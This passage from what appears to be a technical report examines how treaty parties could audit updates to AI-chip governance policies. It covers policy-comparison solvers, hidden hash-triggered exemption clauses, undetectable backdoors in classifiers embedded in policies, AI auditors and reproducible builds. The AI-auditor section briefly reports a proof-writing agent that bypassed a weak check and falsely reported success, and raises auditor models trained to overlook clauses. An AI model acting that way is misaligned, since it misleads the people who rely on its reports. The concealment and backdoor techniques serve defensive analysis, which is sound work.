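Every remaining answer is a job in region B on at least 318 chips. If the owner also adds `(<= n 256)`, the solver reports that no answer exists. This proves that none of the owner's small jobs will change, provided they finish within a year and the assumed chip speed is right.

To find newly allowed jobs, the counterparty swaps the two policies and searches for a job that satisfies `(and P2 (not P1))`. No such job exists. Together, the two queries show whether the new policy is equivalent to the old one, stricter, looser or incomparable, assuming the update doesn't change the code that measures *F*.

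### Margrave and Zelkova

Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2005), in *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*, introduced Margrave, a tool that compares policies written in XACML, a standard language for access rules. They noticed that few organisations can state precisely what their policies should guarantee. An administrator who fixes one leak still needs to know what else the fix changed, so Margrave lists the changes between the two versions without needing a list of requirements.

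Margrave turns each policy into a decision diagram, a branching chart of yes-or-no questions in which every path ends in a decision. It then merges the two charts so that each end point holds a pair of decisions, such as "deny before, permit now". A user can list all the cases with a given pair, or check whether the change itself has a certain property.

Fisler and colleagues tried this comparison on a university's rules for grades, after a careless edit had given teaching assistants the same rights as professors. Their tool, Margrave, listed eight newly permitted combinations. Four of them involved final grades, which the edit should not have touched. Margrave took about two seconds to load the real policy of a conference-management program, with 50 yes-or-no variables, and two milliseconds to run the comparison.

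Margrave handled only part of XACML. Its diagrams contained no arithmetic, so it would treat "*F* ≤ 10²⁵" and "*F* ≤ 10²⁶" as unrelated conditions. Unless the user added a constraint linking them, its analysis would include impossible jobs, with *F* below 10²⁵ but above 10²⁶, and would wrongly report that policy 2 newly allows some of them.

SMT solvers have arithmetic built in. Zelkova, an Amazon tool that Backes and colleagues described in 2018, uses them to compare the policies that protect customers' data on Amazon's cloud. It translates each policy into a formula that is true for a request when some rule allows it and no rule denies it. To check that policy *X* is no more permissive than *Y*, it tests whether *X*'s formula implies *Y*'s.

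In a sample of a million questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds. Wildcards in names make the general problem PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. When the solvers run out of time, Zelkova returns "unknown". A treaty party would have to withhold approval in that case, since a sender could deliberately write a policy that was hard to analyse. The 2018 version also did not provide a counterexample, so a delegation would have learned that the new policy was looser but not which jobs it was looser for.

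A comparison can also mislead if it leaves out other rules that apply to the same request. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user in one company who wants a photo stored by another. The photo's policy grants access to the user's company but does not mention the user. When Zelkova analyzes only that policy, it reports that the user has no access. But the user's company has its own policy that passes the permission on to the user, so Amazon's system allows the request. A governed chip might similarly combine a treaty policy with national rules, and an edit to either could change what the other permits.

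Barnett and colleagues therefore modelled the whole decision procedure and tested the model against Amazon's code on about 1,500 cases. The model and the code gave the same result every time, and the tests revealed two cases that Amazon's public documentation had not covered. Half of the queries took at most 182 milliseconds, and 99% took at most 349.

One team at Amazon uses the model to check proposed changes to company-wide limits for new access that nobody should have and for the loss of access that applications need. Treaty parties would want the same two checks, to find anything new that a policy would let a rival do and any of the chip owner's jobs that it would block. But the model and the code behind it belong to Amazon, so a suspicious outsider could not repeat the tests.

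### Cedar Analysis and SymCert

Cedar Analysis, which AWS released in 2025, is open source, so a counterparty and an owner could each run it on their own computers. Both example policies can be written in Cedar's language. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* demonstrates the tool on a photo-sharing application. The original rule lets people see their own photos and any public image file. A programmer splits it into three shorter rules, one of which forbids access to private files. The tool reports that the new version is "Less Permissive", although the two versions look equivalent, because the prohibition also stops people from seeing their own private photos. After the programmer turns the prohibition into an exception to the rule about image files, the tool reports "Equivalent".

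A party that relies on such a verdict needs a reason to trust the tool. Two properties matter:

- Soundness: if the tool reports that no difference exists, there is none.
- Completeness: if it reports a difference, that difference is real.

An unsound tool could miss a loophole, and an incomplete one could raise a false alarm that delays an agreement. According to Torlak, Zelkova's translation is sound but not complete. SymCert, the framework behind Cedar's analyses, comes with computer-checked proofs that it is both sound and complete.

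Completeness was hard to achieve because a solver can return impossible answers. In one of Torlak's examples, the solver's answer contains a category of courses that is a member of itself. In a chip policy, the equivalent might be a group of data centres that belongs to itself. SymCert adds constraints that rule out such loops wherever they could affect the verdict. It then removes any remaining loops, which are harmless, and converts the answer into a concrete request.

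Torlak used SymCert to build five analyses, which check whether a policy allows everything, whether it denies everything, whether one policy implies another, whether two are equivalent, and whether two have no allowed request in common. Writing and proving all five took one working day. On eight example applications, queries typically took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve on an ordinary quad-core processor. At that speed, a party could compare each new policy with the old one even if a new one arrived every ten minutes, although the examples had at most 15 rules each.

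As with the rest of Cedar, the proofs cover the Lean version, not the Rust version that AWS runs in production. They also don't cover the solver, but this matters less when it finds a difference, because parties can confirm the result by running the counterexample through Cedar's ordinary decision program. Rust Digger's *cedar-policy-symcc*, a copy of the Rust version's documentation, shows how to do this. When the solver reports no difference, there is no counterexample to run, so parties could protect themselves by giving the query to several solvers from different developers. Zelkova already runs several solvers at once, but it does this for speed and takes the first answer. Treaty parties should wait for all the answers and investigate any disagreement.

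### Reading the result

Someone still has to understand the output, and Margrave printed each changed case as a row of ones and zeros. Fisler and colleagues admitted that this format was not refined enough for end users.

A display can also show a policy change as differences in the text, in outcomes or in abstract properties. *Understanding Trigger-Action Programs Through Novel Visualizations of Program Differences*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, presents all three kinds of display for the if-this-then-that rules that people write for smart homes. For a chip policy, an outcome might be "this 10,000-chip job in region B will now stop", and a property might be "no unlicensed job can pass 10²⁶". Outcomes would probably be more useful to an owner. Properties suit a counterparty better because they also cover jobs it has not thought of.

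There is encouraging but limited evidence that such summaries help. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* reports a study with 41 participants. With a summary of the semantic difference, 39 saw that the change added no access and 38 saw that it removed none, in both cases more than twice as many as with the raw text. But the right answer was "no change", which is the easiest result to display, so the task did not test whether people would notice one harmful change in a long list.

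### Differences too large to list

A solver returns one counterexample at a time. The user can exclude it and ask for another, but can't list every difference this way because policies 1 and 2 differ on infinitely many jobs. The table above covers all of them by grouping jobs with the same verdicts, but its size depends on how many conditions the policies contain. Twenty independent yes-or-no conditions would give about a million groups.

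One remedy is to summarise the set of changed jobs, as Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer does for access policies. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* describes the tool's method, which reduces a complex policy to a short list of statements about who has access to what. However, a short list of changed jobs may have to use broad statements that hide a narrow exemption.

Another remedy is to measure how large the difference is. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (D'Antoni, 2024) is about counting the internet addresses involved in a policy, to help decide whether it amounts to public access. Counting works less well for chip policies because most combinations of *n* and *F* will never occur. If we count every whole number of chips up to 100,000 and every whole number of operations up to 10²⁸, the lower limit in region B affects more combinations than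 the lost exemption for small clusters. If we raise the maximum number of operations to 10²⁹, the lost exemption, which hardly matters in practice, affects over five times as many combinations as the lower limit.

Real jobs are a better test of how the policies differ. A chip owner can run both policies on its records from the past year and see which verdicts change, without showing the records to anyone. A counterparty doesn't have its rival's records, so it has to estimate which of the jobs with changed verdicts the rival is likely to run.

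### When the old policy was already bad

A comparison cannot reveal a fault that both policies share. If both exempt the sender's data centres, for example, the exemption will not appear among the differences. Small changes can also add up. If each of ten updates lowers a limit by 20%, the limit ends at about a tenth of its original value. A party can catch this by comparing each new policy with the first policy it accepted as well as the most recent one.

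It can also test the new policy against a fixed requirement. Zelkova's users write such requirements as policies of their own, which serve as upper or lower bounds on what the real policy may allow. Here are three requirements that a party might set for the example policies:

| Requirement | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No unlicensed job passes 10²⁶ | fails: 200 chips, *F* = 2 × 10²⁶ | holds |
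| Every unlicensed job up to 10²⁶ may run | holds | fails: region B, *F* = 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Moving a job between regions never changes its verdict | holds | fails: *F* = 5 × 10²⁵ |

The sender can use the first row to argue honestly for policy 2, since it shows that policy 2 closes a gap policy 1 left open. The third row comes closest to testing fairness. The solver puts one copy of the same job in each region and checks whether the verdicts differ. But a sender could favour its own side by chip type instead of region, and the test would not detect this unless the counterparty thought to vary the chip type too.

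Some parties will not know which requirements to set. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* explains how Access Analyzer helps such users by listing what a policy permits, so that they can identify which of those permissions they intended. A small cloud company could review a chip policy this way without hiring an expert in formal logic.

### Policies that remember past jobs

The comparisons above treat each job separately, but some chip rules, such as the proposed three-month delay before a new job may use unexplained data, depend on earlier events. Suppose the old policy allows any unlicensed job of up to 10²⁶ operations, and the new one allows an owner's unlicensed jobs to total 10²⁶ operations per quarter. Both policies treat the first job of the quarter the same way. If the owner runs two unlicensed jobs of 6 × 10²⁵ operations in one quarter, the old policy allows both, but the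 new one blocks the second. The semantic difference between such policies is therefore a set of job histories rather than a set of single jobs.

A solver can search for a history of two jobs, or ten, for which the old and new policies give different verdicts. Any difference it finds is real, but the search misses differences that appear only in longer histories. For example, a sender could add a rule that allows everything after an owner's thousandth job, and a search of histories up to 999 jobs long would miss it.

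The alternative is to treat the chip's memory as one more input and let the solver choose any value for it. The solver then finds the hidden rule immediately, because it can set the job count to 1,000 directly. But it may also choose values that can never occur. For example, two policies might differ only when the stored total is above 10²⁶, even though both keep it from exceeding that limit. To rule out this false alarm, someone has to prove that the total starts below the limit and that no permitted job can take it above. A solver can check both claims once a person or program has proposed the limit.

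Research on policies with memory is less developed than the tools for single requests. *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies* (Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, 2006) models access rules in a changing environment and identifies several questions that a program can always settle. The questions are written in a form of temporal logic, so a party that uses this approach also has to write its temporal formulas correctly.

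A new policy needs starting values for the records the old one kept, such as how much of the quarterly allowance an owner has used. If updates arrive monthly and each one resets that total to zero, the owner can use three times the intended allowance. Neither policy contains this loophole on its own, so a comparison has to include the code that carries the old records over to the new policy.

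## Why more expressive policy formats are harder to audit

A solver can compare policies 1 and 2 in a fraction of a second because they contain only a few comparisons joined by "and" and "or". The flexHEG designers also want rules that nobody could write that way, and there is an argument that such rules would be much harder for outsiders to check:

1. Governing AI takes rich rules, so the policy format has to be able to state them.
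2. The richer the format, the more it costs to answer questions about what a policy does. Past a certain point, no method can answer them all.
3. A counterparty or owner who did not write the policy has to answer those questions by its own means.
4. Independent auditing therefore gets weaker as the format grows.

Some proposals for AI chip policies call for complex rules. General-purpose logic comes first in Petrie and Aarne's list of 25 design goals. Davidad wants policies that require safety evaluations for any large job that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) or data containing biological sequences. Another of his policies would have the chip run a second AI system that attacks the new model, and release the model only if the attacks fail. He also suggests a worldwide cap of 50,000 tradable tokens for running advanced AI agents.

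A treaty could start with a less expressive policy format. Petrie and colleagues expect that early devices may have to use less sophisticated rules, and a plain limit on operations needs little more than policy 1 and a counter. But developers will look for gaps in a plain limit, and closing each gap usually adds a condition.

Cutler and colleagues designed the Cedar language to be expressive, fast, safe and easy to analyse, and they describe expressiveness as in tension with the other three goals.

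### From threshold tables to general programs

How hard a policy is to audit depends on the question, but "do these two policies ever differ?" is a good test case because every party will ask it.

| Format | Example of a rule | Cost of deciding equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Table of thresholds | region B: at most 10²⁵ operations | one comparison per row |
| Yes/no conditions | licensed, or inspected and offline | up to 2ᵏ cases for *k* conditions |
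| Linear arithmetic | training operations plus twice the operations spent on generated data ≤ 10²⁶ | up to 2ᵏ cases for *k* comparisons, with an arithmetic check for each |
| Rules with memory | at most 10²⁶ operations per quarter | up to 2²ᵐ pairs of stored values if each policy keeps *m* bits |
| General programs | any computation | no general method |

A policy with twenty yes/no conditions has 1,048,576 possible cases, which a computer can check in a moment. With sixty conditions there are more than 10¹⁸, which would take about 36 years to check at a billion cases a second. Solvers usually skip almost all cases, which is why the comparisons in the previous section were quick, but every known method takes exponential time on some inputs.

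Linear arithmetic lets a policy add quantities and multiply them by fixed numbers, but not multiply one unknown quantity by another. This rules out a limit on chip-hours (the number of chips times the hours they run). If whole numbers can be arbitrarily large, no algorithm can settle every question about such products. A chip's numbers have a maximum size, so an algorithm can settle these questions, but it can still be very slow. Cedar, as Cutler and colleagues define it, multiplies only by constants, so other software would have to calculate the chip-hours and pass the result to the policy.

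Statements about "every" object can also make policies harder to check. As the previous section explained, Cedar's tools have to stop the solver from generating groups that contain themselves. Cutler and colleagues found that banning such groups everywhere made the problem undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case, so they apply the ban only to the groups that a policy refers to.

Even a little memory makes policies much harder to audit. Two policies that each store one 64-bit total have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of totals. If the totals had no maximum, a policy with two counters that it could raise, lower and test for zero could simulate any computer program. So a format can become as hard to analyse as a general programming language even if it doesn't look like one.

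The popular policy language Rego, for example, comes from the Datalog family of languages, for which no algorithm can always determine whether two programs are equivalent. Cutler and colleagues conclude that an analyser for Rego would be difficult to build. They also note that Rego has no built-in "allow" or "deny", so each author invents a way to express them and each reader has to work out what the author did.

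### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem states that if a property depends only on what a program does, not on how its text looks, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it has that property.

Here is a sketch of the proof for one property, "this policy allows some unlicensed job above 10²⁶ operations":

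1. Suppose somebody has a perfect checker, which takes any policy program and correctly answers yes or no.
2. Pick any program *A*. Write a policy that first runs *A* to the end, ignores the result, and then allows every job.
3. If *A* eventually stops, this policy allows everything, so the correct answer is yes. If *A* runs forever, the policy never reaches a verdict and allows nothing, so the correct answer is no.
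4. The checker's answer therefore reveals whether *A* stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

With small changes, the same construction works for any other property of behaviour.

Petrie and Aarne mention the theorem but think it is unclear how much it matters for AI workloads. They consider a guarantee processor that has to analyse a developer's job. The processor can avoid the problem by logging operations as they happen, because it then only has to check what the job did, not everything it might have done. Someone auditing a policy cannot do this, because they want to know what the policy will do before accepting it.

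A chip could sensibly be designed to accept only policies that always give a verdict within a fixed time, such as one second. Step 2 of the proof would then fail, but exhaustive testing would still be impractical. An auditor could in principle try every possible job, yet a one-kilobyte job description can take about 10²⁴⁶⁶ different values, which is too many to test however fast the policy runs.

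### A clause that no test will find

SHA-256 is a standard hash function that turns any file into a 256-bit number. Suppose the approvers circulate policy 1 with one addition, where *c* is a fixed number written into the policy:

P₃(job) = block, if SHA-256(description of the job) = *c*; P₁(job), otherwise.

The sender has obtained the description of a rival's planned training run and set *c* to the description's hash. The policy blocks that run and treats every other job exactly as policy 1 does.

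A billion random tests a second for a hundred years would have less than a 1 in 10⁵⁸ chance of hitting a description that matches. A solver does no better, because to find a job that P₁ allows and P₃ blocks, it has to work backwards from *c* to a description, and hash functions are designed to prevent this. Neural networks have not broken any standardised cryptographic primitive so far, as Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). The solver can't show that the clause is harmless either. If the sender had taken *c* from the digits of π, probably nobody would ever find a job that matched it, but the solver would still return "unknown".

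But a person who reads the policy sees the clause immediately. They can't tell which job it blocks, but they can ask what the number is for and refuse the policy until they get a good answer.

This clause is a rather weak attack, because the owner would discover it by testing the targeted job in advance and could escape it by changing one character of the description. A sender would gain more from the reverse clause, which allows any job whose notes contain a password with hash *c*, because it could then exempt as many of its own jobs as it liked. A digital signature would be safer still for the sender. The policy would contain a public key and allow any job signed with the matching private key, so a rival who saw one exempt job could not copy the exemption to another. An ordinary licence works the same way, except that the other parties know whose key it is.

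An auditor cannot simply reject every unexplained number in a policy, because some may be hashes of approved data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors inspect training data and publish its hash, so that a guarantee processor can recognise the data later. A policy built this way might contain thousands of hashes. Anyone can check the hash of a public dataset by recomputing it from the data, but outsiders could not do this for the confidential test material that Davidad would allow. They would have to accept the sender's word for what the hash represents.

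Cedar, as Cutler and colleagues define it, has no hash operator, so a policy author who wanted to block one particular job would have to write its description into the rule, where both readers and solvers could find it. If other software supplied the job's hash as a field, the author could write the hash into the rule instead. A solver would then show that the policy blocks a job with hash *c*, but not which job that is.

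### Classifiers and language models inside a policy

Some rules depend on facts that nobody knows how to define exactly, such as whether a job is doing reinforcement learning. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a trained classifier could guess this from power use, memory use and the traffic between chips. Alternatively, a language model running on local hardware could read the job's logs and look for attempts to disguise the job. The policy would then include the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. A language model can have billions of these, all unexplained, so none would stand out as the strange number did in the hash example.

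Keeping such a classifier secret would make it harder to fool, because a developer with a copy can keep adjusting a forbidden job until it passes. But Petrie and Aarne point out that it would be hard to keep the classifier secret from a state, and that some agreements depend on openness. If the parties publish it, they still need a way to check whether the sender has tampered with it.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in some cases they cannot. A backdoor here is a hidden mechanism that lets whoever holds a secret key change the model's verdict on any input by altering the input slightly. For a chip policy, the sender might change a few insignificant bits in a job's log and get a forbidden job through. There are two main results:

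- **Testing without access to the weights.** Anyone can add a backdoor to any classifier by making it check for a hidden digital signature in the input. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original.
- **Full access to weights and training data.** For certain simple types of model, including a network with one hidden layer, the trainer can follow the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers it starts from. No efficient method can tell the result from an honest model, assuming that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard.

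The first result works for every model, but it assumes that the auditor can only query the model. Treaty parties would have the weights, and might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. The second result covers only simple models. Bogdanov and colleagues extended this kind of result to deeper networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix. Their backdoor lets the trainer change any input in one particular way that barely affects the network's output. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could hardly tell a backdoored network from a clean one. These networks are not language models. Earlier work covers some language models, but according to Bogdanov and colleagues it relies on a form of code-scrambling that is far from practical.

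*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a result in the auditor's favour, but it covers only attackers who can influence a model solely through the labels on its training examples. Their backdoor works only if the model learns in training which inputs trigger it, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could repeat the training and learn the same thing. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory. The result would help a state worried about outsiders corrupting its training data. It helps much less against the sender of a policy, who controls the weights and the random numbers as well as the labels. A counterparty also would not normally have examples of the sender's triggers.

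The parties could try to prevent a backdoor instead of looking for one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that several parties generate the random numbers jointly and that the trainer prove it ran the agreed algorithm. The proof would take considerably more work than the training itself, and the approach is much harder to apply if one side also supplies the expertise. Further training by the recipient may not help, since the signature-based backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to the input helps only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, but this depends on the mathematical structure of the correct answers. It isn't obvious that the correct answers to "is this reinforcement learning?" have any such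 structure.

As a precaution, a treaty could let the classifier block jobs but never allow one that the ordinary rules forbid. A sender with a backdoor could then evade the classifier's own rule, but not the limit on operations.

### Proofs supplied by the author

Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it's still possible to prove things about a particular one. Policy 1 would be just as easy to understand if it were written in Python, a general programming language. But the sender chooses the program, and a sender with something to hide can choose one that is hard to analyse.

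The recipient can respond by making the sender do the work. In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that it meets a stated requirement. For a chip policy, it would work like this:

1. The parties agree on a requirement in formal terms, such as "the policy never allows an unlicensed job with *n* > 256 and *F* > 10²⁶".
2. The author sends the policy with a proof that it meets the requirement.
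3. Each recipient runs its own checker, which confirms that every step of the proof is valid and that the proof is about this exact policy.

Finding a proof can take weeks, but checking it is routine. The recipient relies on the checker, the formal definition of the policy language and its own understanding of the requirement. These are part of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. The recipient doesn't have to trust the author or know how the author found the proof.

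Requiring the sender to supply a proof deals with the hash clause, which neither testing nor the solver could handle. Suppose the sender must prove that the new policy blocks nothing that policy 1 allows. If the sender chose *c* to block a particular job that policy 1 allows, the requirement is false and no valid proof exists. If the sender took *c* from the digits of π, it would have to prove that no allowed job has that hash, which nobody knows how to do. An honest sender would therefore drop the clause, and the recipient never has to find out which job it was aimed at.

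Proofs can also make a solver's answer more trustworthy. When a solver reports that two policies never differ, it can produce a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate program can check. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built checkers for several kinds of certificate, with proofs that the checkers were correct. One was as fast as the fastest unverified checker of its kind. For the software evaluated in the paper, the researchers could then remove the solver from the trusted computing base of Verus, a tool for verifying programs. A counterparty with such a checker could accept a "no difference" result from a solver written by its rival.

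So the extra work of checking a richer format need not fall on the auditor, as long as the parties can state what they want to rule out. But a proof covers only the stated requirement. Like the region test in the previous section, it would miss a bias by chip type unless somebody thought to check for it. Some requirements are very hard to state, including a general ban on future "backdoors". And people train classifiers to detect reinforcement learning because they lack an exact definition of it, so there is no exact requirement to prove that such a classifier meets.

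### Simple rules with complicated inputs

Another objection is that a restricted format may only move the difficulty elsewhere. Cutler and colleagues saw this with Rego, which has no built-in way to follow chains of group membership. Computing the chains in advance made Rego much faster but moved a substantial part of the access logic from the policy into the application.

Policies in simple formats can also be hard to audit. A chip policy could have a single condition that blocks a job if `usesReinforcementLearning` is true. This is the least expressive kind of rule, and any solver can handle it, but some other program has to set the field, and that program might contain the whole classifier. A table of thresholds can also be hard to audit if it is long enough. If it set a separate limit for each of 10,000 data centres, the sender could hide a few generous limits for its own sites, and a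 reader would have to know who owns each site to notice.

Separating the simple rules from the complicated measuring code is still useful if the two change at different rates. The parties could spend a year examining the code that counts operations and then leave it alone, while the rules that use the count change every month. This works only if changes to the measuring code need their own, slower approval. Otherwise, a sender could put the contentious part of an update in that code.

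### AI auditors

The argument also depends on skilled analysis being scarce, but Davidad expects AI to make formal verification much less labour-intensive. He cites HACMS, a 2010s project at the American defence research agency DARPA, as evidence that people can build software without exploitable bugs, and thinks the remaining obstacle is mostly the amount of mental labour required.

AI has begun to supply that labour on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, working on the compiled code, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports proofs of that length. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's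 agents wrote over three million lines of proof about the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), agents worked on a proof about xv6, a small operating system used in teaching. People don't need to read most of the project's 1.6 million lines, because a proof assistant checks them.

Proofs about the code that measures jobs on a governed chip may therefore be feasible, even if that code is long. Rules with memory could be harder to prove things about. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on proofs about real systems that change over time. These proofs often require the agent to find a fact that stays true after every step. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of 70 targets. A treaty party that received a policy with such rules could not count on getting a proof.

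A successful proof can also prove the wrong thing. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes using agents to write security software along with proofs that it was correct. One encoder passed even though it worked for only one of the parameter sets it was meant to support. A key-derivation function got its order wrong and still met every formal requirement. One agent bypassed a weak check and reported success. Ordinary tests and human review of the specifications can catch mistakes that the prover misses.

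Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives similar advice about mathematics. A proof in Lean is strong evidence, but if an AI wrote the code, people should test it before relying on it. The post also mentions a soundness bug in Lean, a flaw that can make a checker accept a false proof. As with solvers, treaty parties could run several independent checkers. Their own experts should also read the requirement, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

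Whether rivals could trust each other's AI auditors depends on what the auditors produce. If a rival's model produces a proof, the recipient can check it regardless of where it came from. If the model gives an example of a flaw, the recipient can run the example. But if the model only reports that it found nothing wrong with the policy, the recipient can't check this. The model may have missed something, or its owner may have trained it to overlook certain clauses.

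A state with strong models of its own can use them to read policies this way. A small cloud company or a state without such models would have to rent one, possibly from a company in the sender's country, which might want to hide a clause. It could reduce this risk by giving the policy to models from several rival countries, since developers in the other countries would probably be glad to expose the clause.

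Petrie and colleagues also suggest that where a device cannot check a claim by itself, the verifier might send an AI auditor to examine the developer's confidential records in a controlled environment and report only its conclusion. An auditor could inspect the secret test material in a policy in the same way. But both sides would have to trust the auditor's judgement, because it could not show anyone the evidence.

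## Reproducible compilation: matching the reviewed source to the code on the chip

Most of the checks described so far apply to a policy's source code or its formal definition, but the guarantee processor runs machine code, which a compiler produces from the source. The approvers sign a hash of this machine code.

Changing one bit of machine code can reverse a rule. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's AI chips reportedly contain 10 to 40 small control processors based on RISC-V, an open processor design. In RISC-V machine code, "branch if less than" and "branch if greater than or equal" differ by one bit. Flipping that bit in a compiled copy of policy 1 could turn its limit on *F* into a minimum without changing the source.

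Whoever compiles the file can make such a change, and so can an intruder on the machine they use. In an attack discovered in 2020, intruders altered SolarWinds's network-management software while the company's own server was compiling it. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers. Having the source is not enough to rule out such tampering, because reviewers must also match it to the product. British reviewers of Huawei's equipment struggled for years to do this.

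### Independent rebuilds

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce an identical file, bit for bit. This is the definition used by Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk about Debian, a widely used version of Linux. Treaty parties could use reproducible builds as follows:

1. The parties agree on the exact source and identify it by its hash.
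2. They fix the compiler, libraries, build scripts and settings in the same way.
3. Each party compiles the source on its own computers.
4. Each party computes the hash of its result and compares it with the others.
5. The approvers sign only if all the hashes match. Otherwise they look for the cause and start again.

The chips must then receive this same file. The May report from Reproducible Builds (2026) makes a similar point about Debian. Compiling a program twice in a test laboratory can show that its build is reproducible, but testers have to reproduce the files Debian actually distributes to find out whether someone has compromised the official build system.

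A party could copy another's hash without compiling anything. To prevent this, each party could first send a hash of its result combined with a secret random number, and reveal the result and the number only after every party has sent its hash.

Confidential test material is harder to handle, because a party can't compile a file it isn't allowed to see. The approvers could keep such material in a separate file and put only its hash in the source. Everyone could then rebuild the program, but those without access to the file still couldn't check the material.

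An owner can follow the same steps if it gets the source before the current policy expires. A small cloud company might prefer to rely on several builders it trusts. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) describes a system in which independent builders sign the hashes of what they compiled and send them to a shared database. A trial version has collected more than 150,000 of these reports. It still depends on one central server, which could withhold a report but not forge a builder's signature.

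Recipients can also check compiled code without rebuilding it. Kettle, a system described in the same May report, compiles software inside a protected area of a processor, which signs a record of the source, tools and output. The recipient must then trust the processor's manufacturer, which may be in a rival's country. The February report from Reproducible Builds (2026) covers a method by Ron and Monperrus, which instead produces a cryptographic proof that a given compiler turned a given source into a given file. Neither method shows that the compiler translates the source faithfully.

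### Why honest builds differ

Two honest parties can compile the same source and get different files. Many build tools write the current date or the name of the source folder into their output. Computers may also list the files in a folder in different orders, and a tool that joins them in the listed order will produce different results. A new version of a compiler can change the compiled file for every program.

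Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) measured some of these causes in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*. They rebuilt 709,816 packages from NixOS, another version of Linux, and compared them with the originals. Of the mismatches they analysed, 14.8% contained a build date, 2.2% settings such as the number of processor cores, 2.2% a random build number, and 1.3% details of the operating system. Together these causes explained only about a fifth of the mismatches, so someone would have to investigate most of the others one at a time.

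Tool versions can greatly affect whether a build is reproducible. After an update to pip, the standard installer for Python packages, the share of reproducible Python packages in the NixOS collection fell to 6% in June 2020. It had risen to 98% by April 2023.

Recent reproducibility rates vary widely. The Debian figures below come from Levsen's talk, and the NixOS figure comes from Malka and colleagues. The Python figures come from *No Snake Oil* by Dietrich and colleagues, which the July report from Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises. The figure for Docker images (packaged applications) comes from Solarin's *It's Not Just Timestamps*, in the February report.

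| Software | Identical rebuilds |
|---|---|
| Debian's next release, ordinary 64-bit PCs, May 2026 | 97.2% |
| Security updates to Debian's current release, same PCs, May 2026 | 82.7% |
| NixOS packages from April 2023 | about 91% |
| Popular Python packages, with two different rebuilding tools | 15.4% and 19.1% |
| Docker images that Solarin could build at all | 2.7% |

Much of the difference probably comes from how hard each project has tried. Debian's developers have worked on the problem for more than a decade. In May 2026, Gevers announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that Debian would keep new packages out of its next release if they couldn't be reproduced, along with existing packages that had stopped being reproducible. Levsen notes in his slides that the release team can still grant exceptions, and he calls reaching 100% reproducibility a political decision, not a technical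 one.

Treaty parties could set a stricter rule, because they would have one small program to deal with instead of tens of thousands written by strangers. Speed should not be a problem either. The NixOS rebuilds took 14,296 hours in total, or about 73 seconds per package, so computers could rebuild a small policy even if a new one arrived every ten minutes. The low rate for Debian's security updates is a warning, though, since these are urgent changes to software already in use, as many pushed policies would be. (The group was small, and only 15 source packages failed.)

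Fixing the causes of differences between builds is safer than accepting nearly identical files, because a one-bit difference is enough to reverse a rule. Programmers can give every build the same artificial date, sort the files, and use the same folder name everywhere. Dietrich and colleagues instead built a tool that ignores harmless differences between Python packages, which raised the share of acceptable rebuilds to 60.2% and 78.9% for the two rebuilding tools. A party that used such a tool would have to trust that it correctly identifies which differences are harmless.

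Each party should also keep a copy of the tools. In a study that the July report covers, Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app store F-Droid had already reproduced once. They could still compile 83%, and 94% of those matched, so they reproduced about 78% overall. Missing components caused most of the failures to compile. A state re-examining a five-year-old policy after a dispute could have the same trouble.

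### The xz backdoor

Rebuilding shows that a file came from a particular source, but not that the source is safe or is the one people reviewed. A 2024 attack on the compression software xz exploited this limitation.

Somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed to xz for about three years and became one of its maintainers. They then added a backdoor that could let them run commands on other people's computers through SSH, the standard program for remote login. The engineer Freund (2024) explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* how he found the backdoor after noticing odd symptoms, including slow logins. In his test, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3.

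The attacker had split the backdoor into two parts. Most of it was in the project's public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The script that unpacked these files and added their contents to the program was only in the release archives, which many Linux distributions used as their source. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (Josefsson, 2025) points out that few people checked the archives against the repository, because the two usually differ in many harmless ways.

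Whether a rebuild would have caught the attack depends on what the rebuilder started from:

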